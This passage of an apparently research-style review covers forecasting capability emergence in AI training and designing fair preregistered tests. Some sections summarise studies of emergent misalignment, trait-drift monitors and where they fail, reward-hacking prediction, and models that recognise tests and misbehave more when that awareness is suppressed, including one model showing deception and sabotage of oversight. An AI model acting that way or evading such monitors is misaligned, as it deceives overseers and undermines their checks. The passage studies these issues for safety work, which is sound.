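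The predictions assumed that the neurons responding most to a given piece of Python grammar would stop changing at some point in training. For all 169 pieces of grammar that Wilam tracked, these neurons were still changing at the last checkpoint, so Wilam could not score seven of the nine predictions. To check that the method could have detected settling, Wilam inserted artificial examples of it into the data, and the method detected 99% of the abrupt ones. An early version of the rule had wrongly reported that 12 of the 169 had settled, because it compared each checkpoint with a later one and only nearby checkpoints were left towards the end of training.

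This kind of drift is a problem for any monitor that follows particular neurons. Wilam took the neurons identified at 84 billion tokens, removed them from the finished model, and couldn't distinguish the effect from that of removing a random set. The model could still handle the grammar, but by then it relied on other neurons, so a monitor built around the original set would have been measuring the wrong part of the network.

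## Predictions and internal measurements in large models

Howe's tests combined a recorded forecast with a signal from inside the network. Work on much larger models has so far included only one or the other. Some developers have registered forecasts of loss and test scores, made without looking inside the model. Others have followed internal features through later stages of training without recording beforehand what they expected to see.

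### GPT-4's registered predictions

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two forecasts for what was then a frontier run. A run of that size was too expensive to tune by trial and error, so OpenAI built training methods meant to behave predictably at every scale, trained smaller models with them, and extrapolated. It first forecast GPT-4's final loss on its own internal code, which it had kept out of the training data. It fitted

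*L*(*C*) = *aC*^*b* + *c*,

where *C* is the computation used in training and *c* is the loss that no amount of computation would remove. The exponent *b* is negative, so the first term shrinks as *C* grows. If *b* were −0.05, for example, 10,000 times as much computation would reduce that term to 63% of its size. The models in the fit had used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after the run started, using no results from it, and the forecast proved highly accurate.

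A loss figure doesn't indicate what a model can do, so OpenAI also forecast results on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python programming problems. The pass rate on a problem is the share of attempts that produce working code. OpenAI found that, approximately,

−(average of log pass rate) = *αC*^(−*k*),

with *α* and *k* positive. Suppose a small model has a typical pass rate of 10% and *k* is 0.2. A thousand times as much computation would then raise the pass rate to 56%. Plotted as two points, that would look like a sudden new ability, but on this formula it is steady progress. The HumanEval forecasts used models with at most one thousandth of GPT-4's computation, and OpenAI registered them before training finished.

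OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them. It published the curve for only the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. It reports that the other five forecasts did almost as well. The main exception was that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems. This may be partly because the measure magnifies small shortfalls near a perfect score. For example, its value triples if the pass rate is 97% instead of 99%.

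The 15 omitted problems matter more for early warning than the forecast's error. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so the method works only if every small model solves each problem at least once in many attempts. A problem that small models never solve has no trend to extrapolate. The forecast therefore covered abilities that the smaller models already had in a weak form and left out the ones most likely to appear for the first time in GPT-4.

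OpenAI cited a task called Hindsight Neglect as an example of one where a model's ability is hard to predict. The model reads how a bet turned out and has to judge whether taking it was sensible given the odds. The task came from a contest for problems on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. GPT-4 reversed that trend, so extrapolating from smaller models would have given the wrong direction.

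The HumanEval forecast was prospective, but OpenAI disclosed it together with the results, so readers have to take OpenAI's word for when it was made. OpenAI wrote that it planned to "register performance predictions across various capabilities before large model training begins", and hoped that this would become a common goal in the field.

### Forecasting from smaller models since GPT-4

Marin, an open model-building project, has publicly registered forecasts of this kind. It trained a series of models called Delphi, using between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 10²³ arithmetic operations for each. According to the card for one model, *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, a forecast registered in advance came within 0.2% of the final loss of the largest model, which has 25 billion parameters. The forecast used 300 times less computation than training that model.

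The team then registered a predicted loss of 2.252 for a model with 129 billion parameters, of which 16 billion are active at a time. Liang (2026) reports in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* that the finished model achieved a lower loss. In a warning system, underestimating a model in this way would be more dangerous than overestimating it.

Marin forecasts benchmark scores in two steps. It extrapolates a gradual score, such as the log-probability of the right answer, and then converts that into accuracy using an S-shaped curve fitted to other models. Accuracy in the Delphi models stays near chance below about 10²¹ operations, while the gradual score improves smoothly.

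Such forecasts can extrapolate further in some set-ups than in others. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) used smaller models and earlier checkpoints to "predict" the pass rate of Pythia-12B, which had already finished training. The predictions were useful when based on models trained with at least about a hundredth of the target's computation, and unreliable below that. OpenAI had made successful predictions from models with a thousandth of the target's computation, perhaps because it designed its training to be predictable.

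*Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* (2025) groups tasks by difficulty, much as OpenAI did, and reports an average error of 1.55% across eight benchmarks for a 70-billion-parameter model. It extrapolates only the tasks that follow a regular trend, then estimates the full score from those. A low average error on whole benchmarks is therefore little evidence of whether the method could predict success on a task that smaller models always fail.

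*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) addresses those tasks by giving models graded amounts of extra information that makes each question easier, so that even small models score above zero. Accuracy rises smoothly with the amount of help, so the researchers can extrapolate the trend. They used Delphi models with at most 10²⁰ operations to forecast the 10²³ model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. That model scored 25.9%. The hinted forecast was within 3 percentage points of this score, while a standard forecast was 13 points too low. Adding models a hundred times larger to the standard fit reduced its error only to 12 points. Across GSM8K and two much harder tests, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

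Forecasts from smaller models are hard for internal signals to beat because they are available before the large model's training begins. But they can't account for anything that happens during the run, and the ones described here predict a final score rather than the step at which an ability will appear. Internal signals could add the most where small models show no trend. The results with hints suggest that developers can forecast some of these cases without internal measurements, by using better tests or fine-tuning the small models on the task.

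### A feature that rose while the misalignment score was zero

The main internal-signal studies of larger models concern misaligned behaviour, not capability. They look at fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model further on a small, specialised set of examples. If those examples contain insecure code or bad medical advice, the model may start giving malicious answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The model could already write such answers, but fine-tuning makes it more likely to do so.

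Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) studied this at OpenAI in GPT-4o, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into a small number of active features drawn from a large dictionary, in this case one of 2.1 million features. They compared each feature's average activation before and after fine-tuning on bad examples and kept the 1,000 whose activation rose most. They then added each one to the original model's activations to see whether the model became misaligned, and subtracted it in misaligned models to see whether they recovered.

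Ten features passed this screening. The one with the strongest effect, which the team named the "toxic persona" feature, responds to toxic speech by morally questionable characters. Its rise perfectly separated misaligned models from aligned ones across the fine-tuning subjects they examined.

The team then varied the proportion of bad examples in sets of 6,000. When 5% of the examples were insecure code or wrong health advice, the toxic persona feature was already substantially more active, but the misalignment score was 0%. Misaligned answers appeared when 25% of the health examples or 75% of the code examples were bad.

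Each mixture was used to fine-tune a separate model, which was measured after its training ended. The result therefore shows that the feature responds to smaller proportions of bad data than the behavioural test does, but not that it changes earlier in training. A developer whose data contained 5% bad examples would have received an alarm about a model whose final score on the behavioural test was 0%.

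That alarm might not be false, because the 0% score came from 44 prompts, which could easily miss rare misbehaviour. Wang and colleagues also examined a model trained to cheat on coding tasks. It too scored 0%, but the toxic persona feature was more active in it, and other tests found more deception and more sabotage of oversight. In that case, the feature apparently reflected a real problem that the main test had missed.

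The team found the feature in hindsight, by studying models it already knew to be misaligned. To see how much this mattered, the researchers ranked the features again using the fine-tuning examples instead of the misalignment prompts. The toxic persona feature and three features related to sarcasm were still among the top 100. A list of that length is short enough to search by hand, but finding which features cause the misbehaviour still relied on a test for a kind of misbehaviour that people already knew about. The team suggests building an early-warning system from such features but leaves open whether it could find problems before they become visible.

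### Seven traits tracked through fine-tuning

In a later study, *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) followed internal changes within individual runs of four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They chose seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they gave the original model instructions to show it and instructions to do the opposite, each paired with the same 30 questions. They used the difference between the average activations in the two conditions as the direction for that trait.

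Every ten steps during fine-tuning, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and computed

drift = (*h*ₖ − *h*₀) · *d*,

where *h*ₖ is the average activation at checkpoint *k*, *h*₀ is the average before fine-tuning, and *d* is the trait's direction. The seven drifts went into a random forest (a predictor that averages many decision trees), which estimated the share of the model's answers that were misaligned. The team called a checkpoint dangerous if the measured share exceeded 6%, and the monitor raised an alarm if its estimate did.

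The monitor was built on four fine-tuning data sets and tested on three others. The test included 468 checkpoints from 36 runs. The monitor missed 4 of the 217 dangerous checkpoints and flagged 5 safe ones.

| What the monitor used | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Drift along all seven traits | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Drift along one "evil persona" direction | 3.7% | 25.5% |
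| Position on the main axis of drift only | 18.9% | 4.8% |
| Total change in activations, in any direction | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

The choice of traits mattered. When the team substituted seven unrelated ones, such as humour and formality, the monitor missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints. The internal signal also detected misalignment clearly better than the loss did.

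However, the monitor gave very little advance warning. Of the 24 runs that became dangerous, it raised an alarm before the crossing in four, at the same checkpoint as the crossing in 16, and after the crossing in four. The median lead was zero and the mean was 0.4 steps. Nghiem and colleagues therefore recommend the monitor as a low-compute way to decide when to run a full behavioural evaluation.

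This is roughly what one would expect, because the random forest was trained to estimate misalignment at the current checkpoint, so even a perfect version would have a lead of zero. Training it to estimate the level 20 steps later would be a better test of advance warning. An early signal may exist, because all five false positives came in runs that later became dangerous.

None of the 12 runs that stayed safe raised an alarm. By the calculation used for Howe's blocked runs, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 22%, or even higher because all 12 used the same data set. In a more demanding comparison, the team fine-tuned models on identical questions about extreme sports, with either dangerous or sensible answers. In two of the four models, the sensible answers produced 65% and 72% as much drift as the dangerous ones, but the monitor's estimates of misalignment stayed much lower.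 Across all the checkpoints, the monitor missed 6.2% of the dangerous ones and flagged 0.9% of the safe ones.

The monitor did not transfer reliably to other setups. The main experiments used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights without changing the original ones. When the team trained all the weights instead, the monitor missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, it missed every one. Refitting it to that model's own runs reduced the misses to 16.4%, but this requires examples of the model becoming dangerous. The monitor also failed on models that were already misaligned when fine-tuning began, and refitting did not fix this.

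Results on models this small may not carry over to much larger ones. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and found consistent emergent misalignment in only two, which had 235 billion and 671 billion parameters. In the runs that became misaligned, the model had already learned an average of 93% of the coding task by the last checkpoint before misalignment appeared. Task progress is therefore another simple signal that an internal monitor should have to outperform, although task progress would probably give many false alarms in models that learn the task and stay aligned.

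At least one prospective monitor exists for post-training. Barez and colleagues describe a model that predicts future reward hacking, in which an AI system earns high rewards while the quality of its work falls. The predictor's AUROC was 0.82. It uses measurements such as the variety of the system's outputs and how far its behaviour has drifted, so it doesn't need the network's activations.

A more basic problem with applying the misalignment monitors to capabilities is that a capability still forming in pretraining may have no direction to track. The monitors measured how strongly fine-tuning moved the model along the toxic persona feature and the seven trait directions, which all existed before fine-tuning. Developers would instead need to know which parts of the capability form first, as Howe did for induction, and watch for those.

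### Training snapshots in system cards

Developers often release a model with a system card, a document that describes how they tested it. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (September 2025) includes what Anthropic believed to be the first audit of a frontier model's internals before release. Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on one post-training snapshot, checked that it still worked on others, and used it to compare feature activations in an early post-training snapshot and the final model.

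On tests designed to tempt the model into misbehaving, several of the ten features that had grown most were related to fake or fictional content. One responds to false statements and promotes words such as "fake" and "suspicious". Over the same period, the model became more likely to say that it was being tested. Two snapshots are not enough to show which change came first.

The comparison was a search for whatever had changed most, so it did not test a prediction. Anthropic separately tested whether the features affected behaviour. On 100 tempting scenarios, the final model said more than 80% of the time that it was being tested, and it never misbehaved. Suppressing features and directions linked to this awareness raised misbehaviour to as much as 8% or 9%, depending on which was suppressed. Suppressing random features produced no misbehaviour. But in the earlier snapshot, the features only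 weakly predicted which individual responses would be misaligned.

Recognising a test is more like a capability than the misbehaviour in the fine-tuning studies is. But Anthropic suspects that the model could already recognise tests near the start of post-training and that this recognition then became more prominent. If so, an existing ability came to have more influence between the snapshots, and there was no emergence to predict.

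The card also describes a way to exaggerate what training has changed using only the model's outputs. For each possible next token, it computes

amplified score = new score + *α*(new score − old score),

where the old score comes from an earlier snapshot or an earlier model. With *α* set to 1, the amplified model recognised tests more often, and sooner in its answers, than Claude Sonnet 4.5 itself. Anthropic used this to make rare behaviours easier to find, but a developer could also apply it midway through training and see whether the exaggerated behaviour later appears on its own. That would make it another rival to internal signals, and a cheap one.

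Later cards continue this kind of work. The one for Claude Mythos Preview has sections on monitoring activations during reinforcement learning and on how post-training affected what Anthropic calls "transgressive" actions. *White-Box Interpretability*, an unofficial summary of that card, notes that a feature's effects can change over post-training. An alarm threshold set on an early snapshot could therefore mean something different by the end of the run, even if the feature were still easy to find.

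In its card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model's internal representations appear largely able to distinguish tests from real use, though this has had only modest effects on behaviour so far. Stronger effects would make it harder to forecast an emergence event, because the score on a test the model may recognise determines whether the event has happened.

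## How to design a fair prospective test of a frontier training run

For a prospective test of a frontier run, the best guide is a system that seismologists built to test earthquake forecasts.

*The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability* (Schorlemmer, Werner and colleagues, 2018) describes this system, called CSEP. It began in California in 2007 and grew to four testing centres and more than 400 models and model versions. A research group submits a forecast with "zero degrees of freedom", meaning it leaves nothing to decide later. The centre scores the forecast against an earthquake catalogue agreed on beforehand, and neither the forecasters nor the testers may reinterpret its entries. If a forecast changes from day to day, the centre installs the group's code and runs it automatically.

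Schorlemmer and colleagues warn that modellers who test a forecast on old data, even data they set aside, may have unknowingly built some knowledge of the outcome into the forecast. A developer could copy most of CSEP's rules, but usually has only one frontier run to test on at a time, while new earthquakes keep occurring.

### What to fix before training starts

The registration should include the program that computes the signal and raises the alarm, because a description in words can fit many different alarms. Suppose a developer registers that "a rise in probe accuracy in the middle layers" will precede an ability. With five middle layers, four reasonable ways of smoothing the curve and ten possible thresholds, that description fits 200 alarms, and the developer can pick whichever worked best after seeing the run.

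The program also has to work on a network that doesn't exist yet. A frontier model has more layers and heads than the small models where researchers found the signal, so the program needs a rule for where to look, such as taking the highest-scoring head in the first quarter of the layers. Testing it on a smaller model of the same design would catch most of the bugs before the developer freezes the code.

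The forecast also has to name a specific capability and an absolute pass mark. "Better at mathematics" could describe almost any checkpoint. Nobody can apply a pass mark of half the model's eventual best score until training ends, and Howe gave up such definitions after they had failed twice. A model can still pass an absolute mark by luck. Suppose the mark is 50% on 500 fresh problems, and the model's true success rate stays at 48% for ten checkpoints. It has about a one in five chance of passing at each checkpoint, and an 89% chance of passing at least once. Requiring two passes in a row, as Howe did, cuts this to about 27%.

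A score also depends on how hard the evaluators try to bring the ability out. They can show the model worked examples, allow it many attempts, give it tools or fine-tune it on the task. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) found that fine-tuning lets weaker models rise above chance, and that with more fine-tuning data, even weaker models do. If the registration doesn't fix the effort, evaluators can change whether the event falls within the forecast interval by trying more or less hard. The registration should therefore list the prompts, the number of attempts, the tools and any fine-tuning data. A developer might register two events for each capability, one with ordinary prompts and one after a fixed amount of fine-tuning. The second is more relevant to misuse if outsiders will be able to fine-tune the model.

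The forecast should be an interval with a probability attached, because a prediction that an ability will appear "soon" is too vague to test and a prediction of the exact step will almost always be wrong. The developer can set the interval by applying the rule to earlier runs and recording its errors. If the new run resembles *n* earlier ones, the chance that its error is no larger than the largest of theirs is at least *n*/(*n* + 1), so a 90% interval needs at least nine earlier runs. A frontier run is bigger than all its predecessors, so this guarantee doesn't strictly apply, and the developer should probably widen the interval. The forecast should also give a separate probability that the ability won't appear in the run at all.

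Finally, outsiders need proof of when the developer made the forecast. The simplest way to provide it is to deposit the forecast in a public registry that records the date. If this would reveal trade secrets, the developer can publish a hash instead. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, and changing a single comma produces a completely different string. Nobody can feasibly work backwards from the string to the file, but once the developer releases the file, anyone can recompute the string and check that it matches. The file should contain random text, because otherwise an outsider could hash likely forecasts one by one until the strings matched. OpenAI could have used a hash to prove when it made its GPT-4 forecasts without revealing them.

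Even with a hash, a developer could seal several contradictory forecasts and open only the one that comes true. Sixteen sealed files can cover every combination of four yes-or-no outcomes, so one is certain to be perfect. The developer should therefore publish a complete list of its sealed files and a date for opening all of them. An outside auditor would also have to confirm the training start date from the computing logs, because a hash doesn't show that the forecast was sealed before training started.

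### Keeping the two teams apart

The team that reads the network's internals and the team that runs the behavioural evaluations should work separately until the run is over. Evaluators who know that an alarm has gone off may try one more prompt or mark an ambiguous answer correct, which could make the capability seem to appear when predicted. The internals team may likewise interpret an unclear measurement as an alarm if it can see that scores have started to rise. Frozen code removes most of this discretion, but someone still has to decide what to do when a measurement fails or a checkpoint is corrupted.

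Each alarm should go to a third party, who records the time and tells neither team. The evaluators should test every checkpoint on the registered schedule, whether or not an alarm has gone off. If they can wait until training ends, they can also score the checkpoints in shuffled order, without knowing which step each one came from.

Complete separation would be reckless when the ability is dangerous. The registration should name someone who can see both sets of results and share them if safety requires it. That person would record when they shared the results, and the developer would report forecasts still open at that time separately from the rest.

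### The forecasts an internal signal has to beat

The registration should also contain frozen versions of the rival forecasts, which don't use the network's internals, preferably written by people who want those forecasts to succeed. In the simplest, a loss threshold, the developer finds the loss at which the ability appeared in earlier runs and predicts when the new run will reach it. Others extrapolate from smaller models or rely on early behavioural improvement, such as a rise in the log-probability of the right answer.

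Fine-tuning provides a rival forecast for abilities at which current models still perform at chance. Snell and colleagues tested this with OpenLLaMA, a family of open models. They fine-tuned partly trained copies of the 3-billion-parameter model on different amounts of task data. For each amount, they plotted the score against the model's pretraining loss. The curve was flat at high loss and began to climb below a certain loss, which they treated as the emergence point. They modelled how this point moves with

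*E*(*D*) = *k*(log *D*)^*α* + *C*,

where *D* is the number of fine-tuning examples, and *k*, *α* and *C* are fitted constants. They then extrapolated down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt to predict where the ability would emerge without fine-tuning.

The predictions came within 0.1 nats of the true emergence point on all four benchmarks. The team left out the later checkpoints to measure how far in advance the method could predict emergence. It needed models trained with about a quarter of the computation required for emergence on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and GSM8K, and about half on CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) and CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical).

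The team made these predictions after larger models had already gained all four abilities, so the predictions were not prospective. The tolerance of 0.1 nats is also quite loose. Snell and colleagues made a separate forecast for LLaMA 2, Meta's open model family. They predicted that the ability to solve difficult programming problems would emerge 0.15 nats beyond the largest model, which had 70 billion parameters, and estimated that this would take a model with about 325 billion parameters.

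Still, fine-tuning would be a strong baseline to compare with internal signals. Snell and colleagues found that models of different sizes perform similarly if they have the same loss, so a developer could fine-tune early checkpoints of the frontier run itself. In a model of fixed size, computation grows in proportion to the number of tokens processed, so if the fourfold lead carried over, a developer a quarter of the way through pretraining could forecast an ability that would appear at the end.

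Multiple-choice exam scores are poor targets for any of these forecasts. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) examined five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks to find out why scores are hard to predict. Accuracy depends on whether the right option gets more probability than each wrong one. If the probability of the right option rises from 10% to 20% while that of one wrong option rises from 5% to 25%, the model has become more likely to give the right answer but is now marked wrong.

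On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the log-probability of the right answer followed training computation closely (a correlation above 0.75) for about 90% of the questions. Rescaling the probabilities so that the listed options added up to 1 reduced that share to 40%. Converting them to right or wrong answers weakened the relationship further. A gradual score based on the rescaled probabilities didn't restore it, because rescaling brings in the probabilities of the wrong options, which weaken the relationship. For a registered event, it would be better to have the model write its answer and a program check it. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that researchers might also learn to forecast the probabilities of the wrong options.

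CSEP's results show that a simple rival can be hard to beat. One of the best earthquake models for California, known as HKJ, smooths out the locations of past earthquakes, including many small ones. Researchers built 16 hybrids that combined HKJ with other information, such as how fast the ground is deforming. On the 2006–2010 earthquakes used to fit the hybrids, five were significantly more informative than HKJ, even after a penalty for the extra fitted numbers. Bayona, Savran and colleagues (2022) then scored all 16 on the 40 target earthquakes of the following ten years and found that none was significantly better than HKJ (*Prospective evaluation of multiplicative hybrid earthquake forecasting models in California*). They think the fitted relationships were not stable over time. The penalty, a standard guard against overfitting, was not enough to show whether a hybrid would beat HKJ on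 later earthquakes.

### Scoring the forecasts

A developer can lengthen the lead time of almost any alarm by lowering its threshold, but this also produces more false alarms. Lead times are therefore comparable only at the same false-alarm rate. Howe compared lead times only among rules that raised false alarms on at most 5% of runs in which the ability never appeared. Each rule could raise one alarm per run. An alarm raised after the ability appeared scored zero, and a run that gained the ability without an alarm counted as a miss. Howe also required at least five runs without the ability in each part of the data, after a rule fitted with only one such run proved worthless.

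One frontier run can't establish a 5% false-alarm rate, so the developer would have to set the threshold on smaller blocked runs. The frontier run is then a weak check, because even if five registered abilities never appear and none of them triggers an alarm, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 45%. An alarm for an ability still missing at the end of training is also ambiguous, because the ability might have appeared with more training. Howe kept such cases separate from runs in which the ability could not form.

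Coverage is the share of events that fall inside their forecast intervals, and 90% intervals should contain about 90% of events. But a developer can get perfect coverage by making every interval as long as the run. The interval score prevents this by adding a penalty for misses to the width. For a 90% interval,

score = width + 20 × (distance by which the event falls outside),

and lower is better. An interval of 300 steps that misses by 50 scores 1,300, slightly worse than an interval of 1,250 steps that contains the event.

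For the probability that an ability will appear at all, the developer can use the Brier score, (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the ability appears and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is again better. If the forecaster believes the true chance is *q*, the score to expect from reporting *p* is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The expected score is smallest when *p* equals *q*, so the best strategy is to report one's real belief. A score with this property is called proper. A forecaster who believes 70% can expect a score of 0.21 by reporting 70%, but 0.30 by reporting 100%. The score can also reward accurate predictions of timing if the forecaster gives a probability that the ability will have appeared by each of several checkpoints.

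CSEP mainly uses likelihoods, which measure how probable the forecast made the earthquakes that then happened. *Enhancing the statistical evaluation of earthquake forecasts* (2024) connects this method to the scoring rules of decision theory. In practice, these rules differ mainly in how heavily they penalize false confidence. If an ability appears, a forecast of 1% instead of 10% raises the Brier score from 0.81 to 0.98, but it doubles the logarithmic penalty, −log *p*, from 2.3 to 4.6. A forecast of zero makes the logarithmic penalty infinite. The logarithmic penalty seems the better choice for dangerous abilities, because the worst mistake is to be almost certain that an ability won't appear when it does.

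### Twelve forecasts in one run

A developer with one frontier run can still test several forecasts by registering several capabilities. The capabilities don't have to be new to the world. Pretraining starts from random weights, so each new model has to gain even familiar abilities again. One entry in the registration might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Part | Example entry |
|---|---|
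| Capability | Multiplying two three-digit numbers without writing out the steps |
| Event | At least 50% correct on 500 fresh problems, at two scheduled checkpoints in a row |
| Elicitation | Eight worked examples in the prompt, one attempt per problem, no fine-tuning |
| Signal | Output of the frozen program at each scheduled checkpoint, with an alarm at 0.30 |
| Chance of the event during pretraining | 85% before training starts, 95% after an alarm |
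| Timing, if the alarm comes at *T* tokens | If the event occurs, a 90% chance that it falls between 1.1*T* and 1.4*T* |
| Main rival | An interval of the same width, placed using the loss curve |

Suppose the developer registers 12 capabilities in this way. A forecast is a hit if the event falls inside the interval, or if neither an alarm nor an event occurs. Suppose also that the best rival is right half the time. If the internal signal is really no better than that, its chance of 10 or more hits is

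(66 + 12 + 1)/4,096 ≈ 1.9%,

since there are 66 ways to get exactly ten hits, 12 ways to get eleven and one way to get all twelve. A result that good would be reasonable evidence that the signal is better than a coin toss.

But the calculation treats the 12 forecasts as independent, and within one run they aren't. If training goes faster than expected, many capabilities will arrive early. Suppose the capabilities form six pairs, and the two forecasts in a pair always succeed or fail together. Getting ten or more hits then requires at least five successful pairs, which has a 7 in 64 chance, or about 11%. If all 12 succeed or fail together, the chance is 50%.

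Seismologists also have to test forecasts on events that aren't independent. Seven of the 40 earthquakes in Bayona and colleagues' test came from a single sequence near Ridgecrest, within three days in July 2019. The traditional CSEP tests treat earthquakes as independent, so Bayona and colleagues added tests that score only whether each small area had any earthquakes. A developer could similarly group related capabilities in the registration and count each group once, although this leaves fewer trials.

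Ten hits out of 12 are much less convincing when the signal is compared directly with a rival than when the rival is assumed to be right exactly half the time. In a real test, the rival makes forecasts for the same 12 capabilities, and the informative cases are those in which one forecast hits and the other misses. Suppose the signal gets 10 hits and the rival 6. If the signal hit everything the rival did, there are four cases where only the signal hit and none where only the rival did, which would happen by luck about 6% of the time. If their hits overlapped as little as possible, there are six cases where only the signal hit and two where only the rival did, and a result at least that good would happen by luck about 14% of the time.

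A good signal could also fail, because one with a true hit rate of 80% has only a 56% chance of reaching 10 hits. A poor result from one run would therefore not show that the signal is useless, and the developer should keep the frozen rule for later runs so that evidence can accumulate. *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with decadal prospective observations in California* reports on evidence that CSEP collected between 2007 and 2018, when 27 models made more than 50,000 next-day forecasts, with 597 earthquakes to score them against. Only about a quarter of the models got the number of earthquakes right, to within statistical error.

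### When training doesn't follow the plan

Developers usually follow pretraining with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces the attempts that earn high rewards. Pretraining loss makes less sense as a rival predictor at this stage, because the aim is no longer to predict text. Forecasts measured in pretraining tokens also stop making sense, because a step of reinforcement learning is not the same amount of training as a step of pretraining. It would be simplest to register the two stages separately, each with its own signals, intervals and rival predictors.

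Reinforcement learning also makes it more important to fix the number of attempts. A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100. If the evaluation allows 100 attempts, the emergence event might therefore fall in pretraining. If it allows only one, the event might not come until reinforcement learning has made the ability reliable. The success rate over many attempts is also an easily measured behavioural alternative to any internal signal.

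The developer might also change the recipe partway through, for example by adding new data or lowering the learning rate after an unstable period. A lower learning rate would have made Howe's first forecasting rule fail. Howe recommends retesting a monitor after any change that could affect the pace of learning, but there may be no time for that in a frontier run. The registration should include the planned schedule and define what counts as a departure from it, such as a learning rate more than 25% off the plan. After a departure, the developer would close all the open forecasts, including the rivals', and register new ones. Otherwise, the developer could cite a change of recipe to cancel only the forecasts that were about to fail.

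Some changes would disrupt the forecasts less if the forecasts used loss instead of steps or tokens. If learning slows down, the model reaches a given loss later, and the ability may arrive later by the same amount. But loss on the training text isn't comparable before and after a change of data. Snell and colleagues had this problem with two OpenLLaMA versions trained on different text, so they measured the loss of both on the same separate set of web text. A developer could measure loss on one such set throughout a run.

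A test is hardest to score when the developer acts on an alarm and prevents the predicted ability from appearing. Suppose ten alarms go off, and eight of the ten predicted abilities would appear if training continued unchanged. The developer alters the training to block the five with the strongest alarms, all of which would have appeared. Three of the other five then appear. If the blocked abilities count as false alarms, the signal is scored as right 30% of the time. Leaving them out gives 60%, which is still below the correct figure of 80% because the developer removed the clearest cases.

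Many useful responses don't cause this problem. A developer can improve its security, prepare more thorough tests or delay a release without changing what the model learns. If the developer does have to change the training, it could also continue training an unaltered copy from the checkpoint that triggered the warning, in a secure environment, until the forecast interval ends. This would show whether the model would have gained the ability without the change, but it would be expensive and could deliberately create a model with the dangerous ability. For such abilities, it may be better to leave the forecast unscored and judge the method on harmless abilities, where nobody needs to intervene.

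### Working up to a frontier run

Medicine tests early-warning signals in stages. The Early Detection Research Network (EDRN) of the US National Cancer Institute evaluates biomarkers (measurable signs of disease, such as a protein in the blood) in five phases. The phases below follow *Guiding Principles for Biomarker Research*, and the right-hand column gives a rough equivalent of each phase for internal signals.

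| Phase for a cancer biomarker | Equivalent for an internal signal |
|---|---|
| Explore possible markers | Search finished runs for precursors |
| Check that the marker separates people with cancer from people without | Compare runs that gained the ability with blocked runs |
| Test it on samples taken before diagnosis | Apply a frozen rule to saved checkpoints |
| Screen people who have no diagnosis | Make registered forecasts during new runs |
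| Measure whether screening reduces harm | Measure whether warnings lead to better decisions |

For the third phase, EDRN's *Five-Phase Approach and Prospective specimen collection, Retrospective Blinded Evaluation Study Design* describes a method that developers could adopt almost unchanged. Researchers enrol people before anyone knows who will become ill, and collect and process all the samples in the same way. Later, a laboratory tests the samples without knowing which came from people who developed the disease. A developer could save checkpoints on a fixed schedule and later give them to a team that doesn't know when the ability appeared. This would be a held-out test, but a team could use it to test a signal discovered after the run had finished.

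Many markers that looked good earlier fail in the third phase. In *A framework for evaluating biomarkers for early detection*, Bast, Berg and colleagues tested five published combinations of six to eight ovarian cancer markers on blood taken before diagnosis. They compared the combinations with CA125, a single protein that doctors already used. One combination did about as well as CA125, and the other four did worse. The team then built a new model from all 28 markers it had measured, but it didn't beat CA125 either.

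A marker can be accurate at diagnosis but give little advance warning. *Ovarian cancer biomarker performance in prostate, lung, colorectal, and ovarian cancer screening trial specimens* (Bast, Berg and colleagues) compared samples taken at different times. Most of the best markers remained accurate in blood drawn within six months of diagnosis, but all the markers were less accurate in earlier samples. An internal signal could have the same weakness, so a team should report its accuracy at several intervals before the capability appears instead of a single average.

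A marker can also be informative and still add nothing to an existing test. *Prospective evaluation of 92 serum protein biomarkers for early detection* found eight proteins besides CA125 that separated future ovarian cancer patients from healthy women reasonably well, but combining any one of them with CA125 was no better than using CA125 alone. For a frontier run, the developer should register one forecast that combines the rival methods and another that adds the internal signal to them. The difference between the two forecasts' scores measures how much the internal signal adds.

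The fifth phase tests whether acting on the signal helps. The NHS-Galleri trial tested a blood test for many cancers in 142,942 adults in the United Kingdom, according to The ASCO Post's *Annual Galleri Screening Reduced Stage IV Cancer Diagnoses but Missed Primary Endpoint*. The trial didn't achieve its main goal, which was to reduce the number of cancers diagnosed at stage 3 or 4. Diagnoses at stage 4 alone fell by more than 20%, but the organisers had registered that as a secondary goal, so they couldn't present it as the main result. A developer with several scores to choose from should likewise name in advance the one that will decide whether the signal passed.

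## Checkpoint access, storage and computing cost

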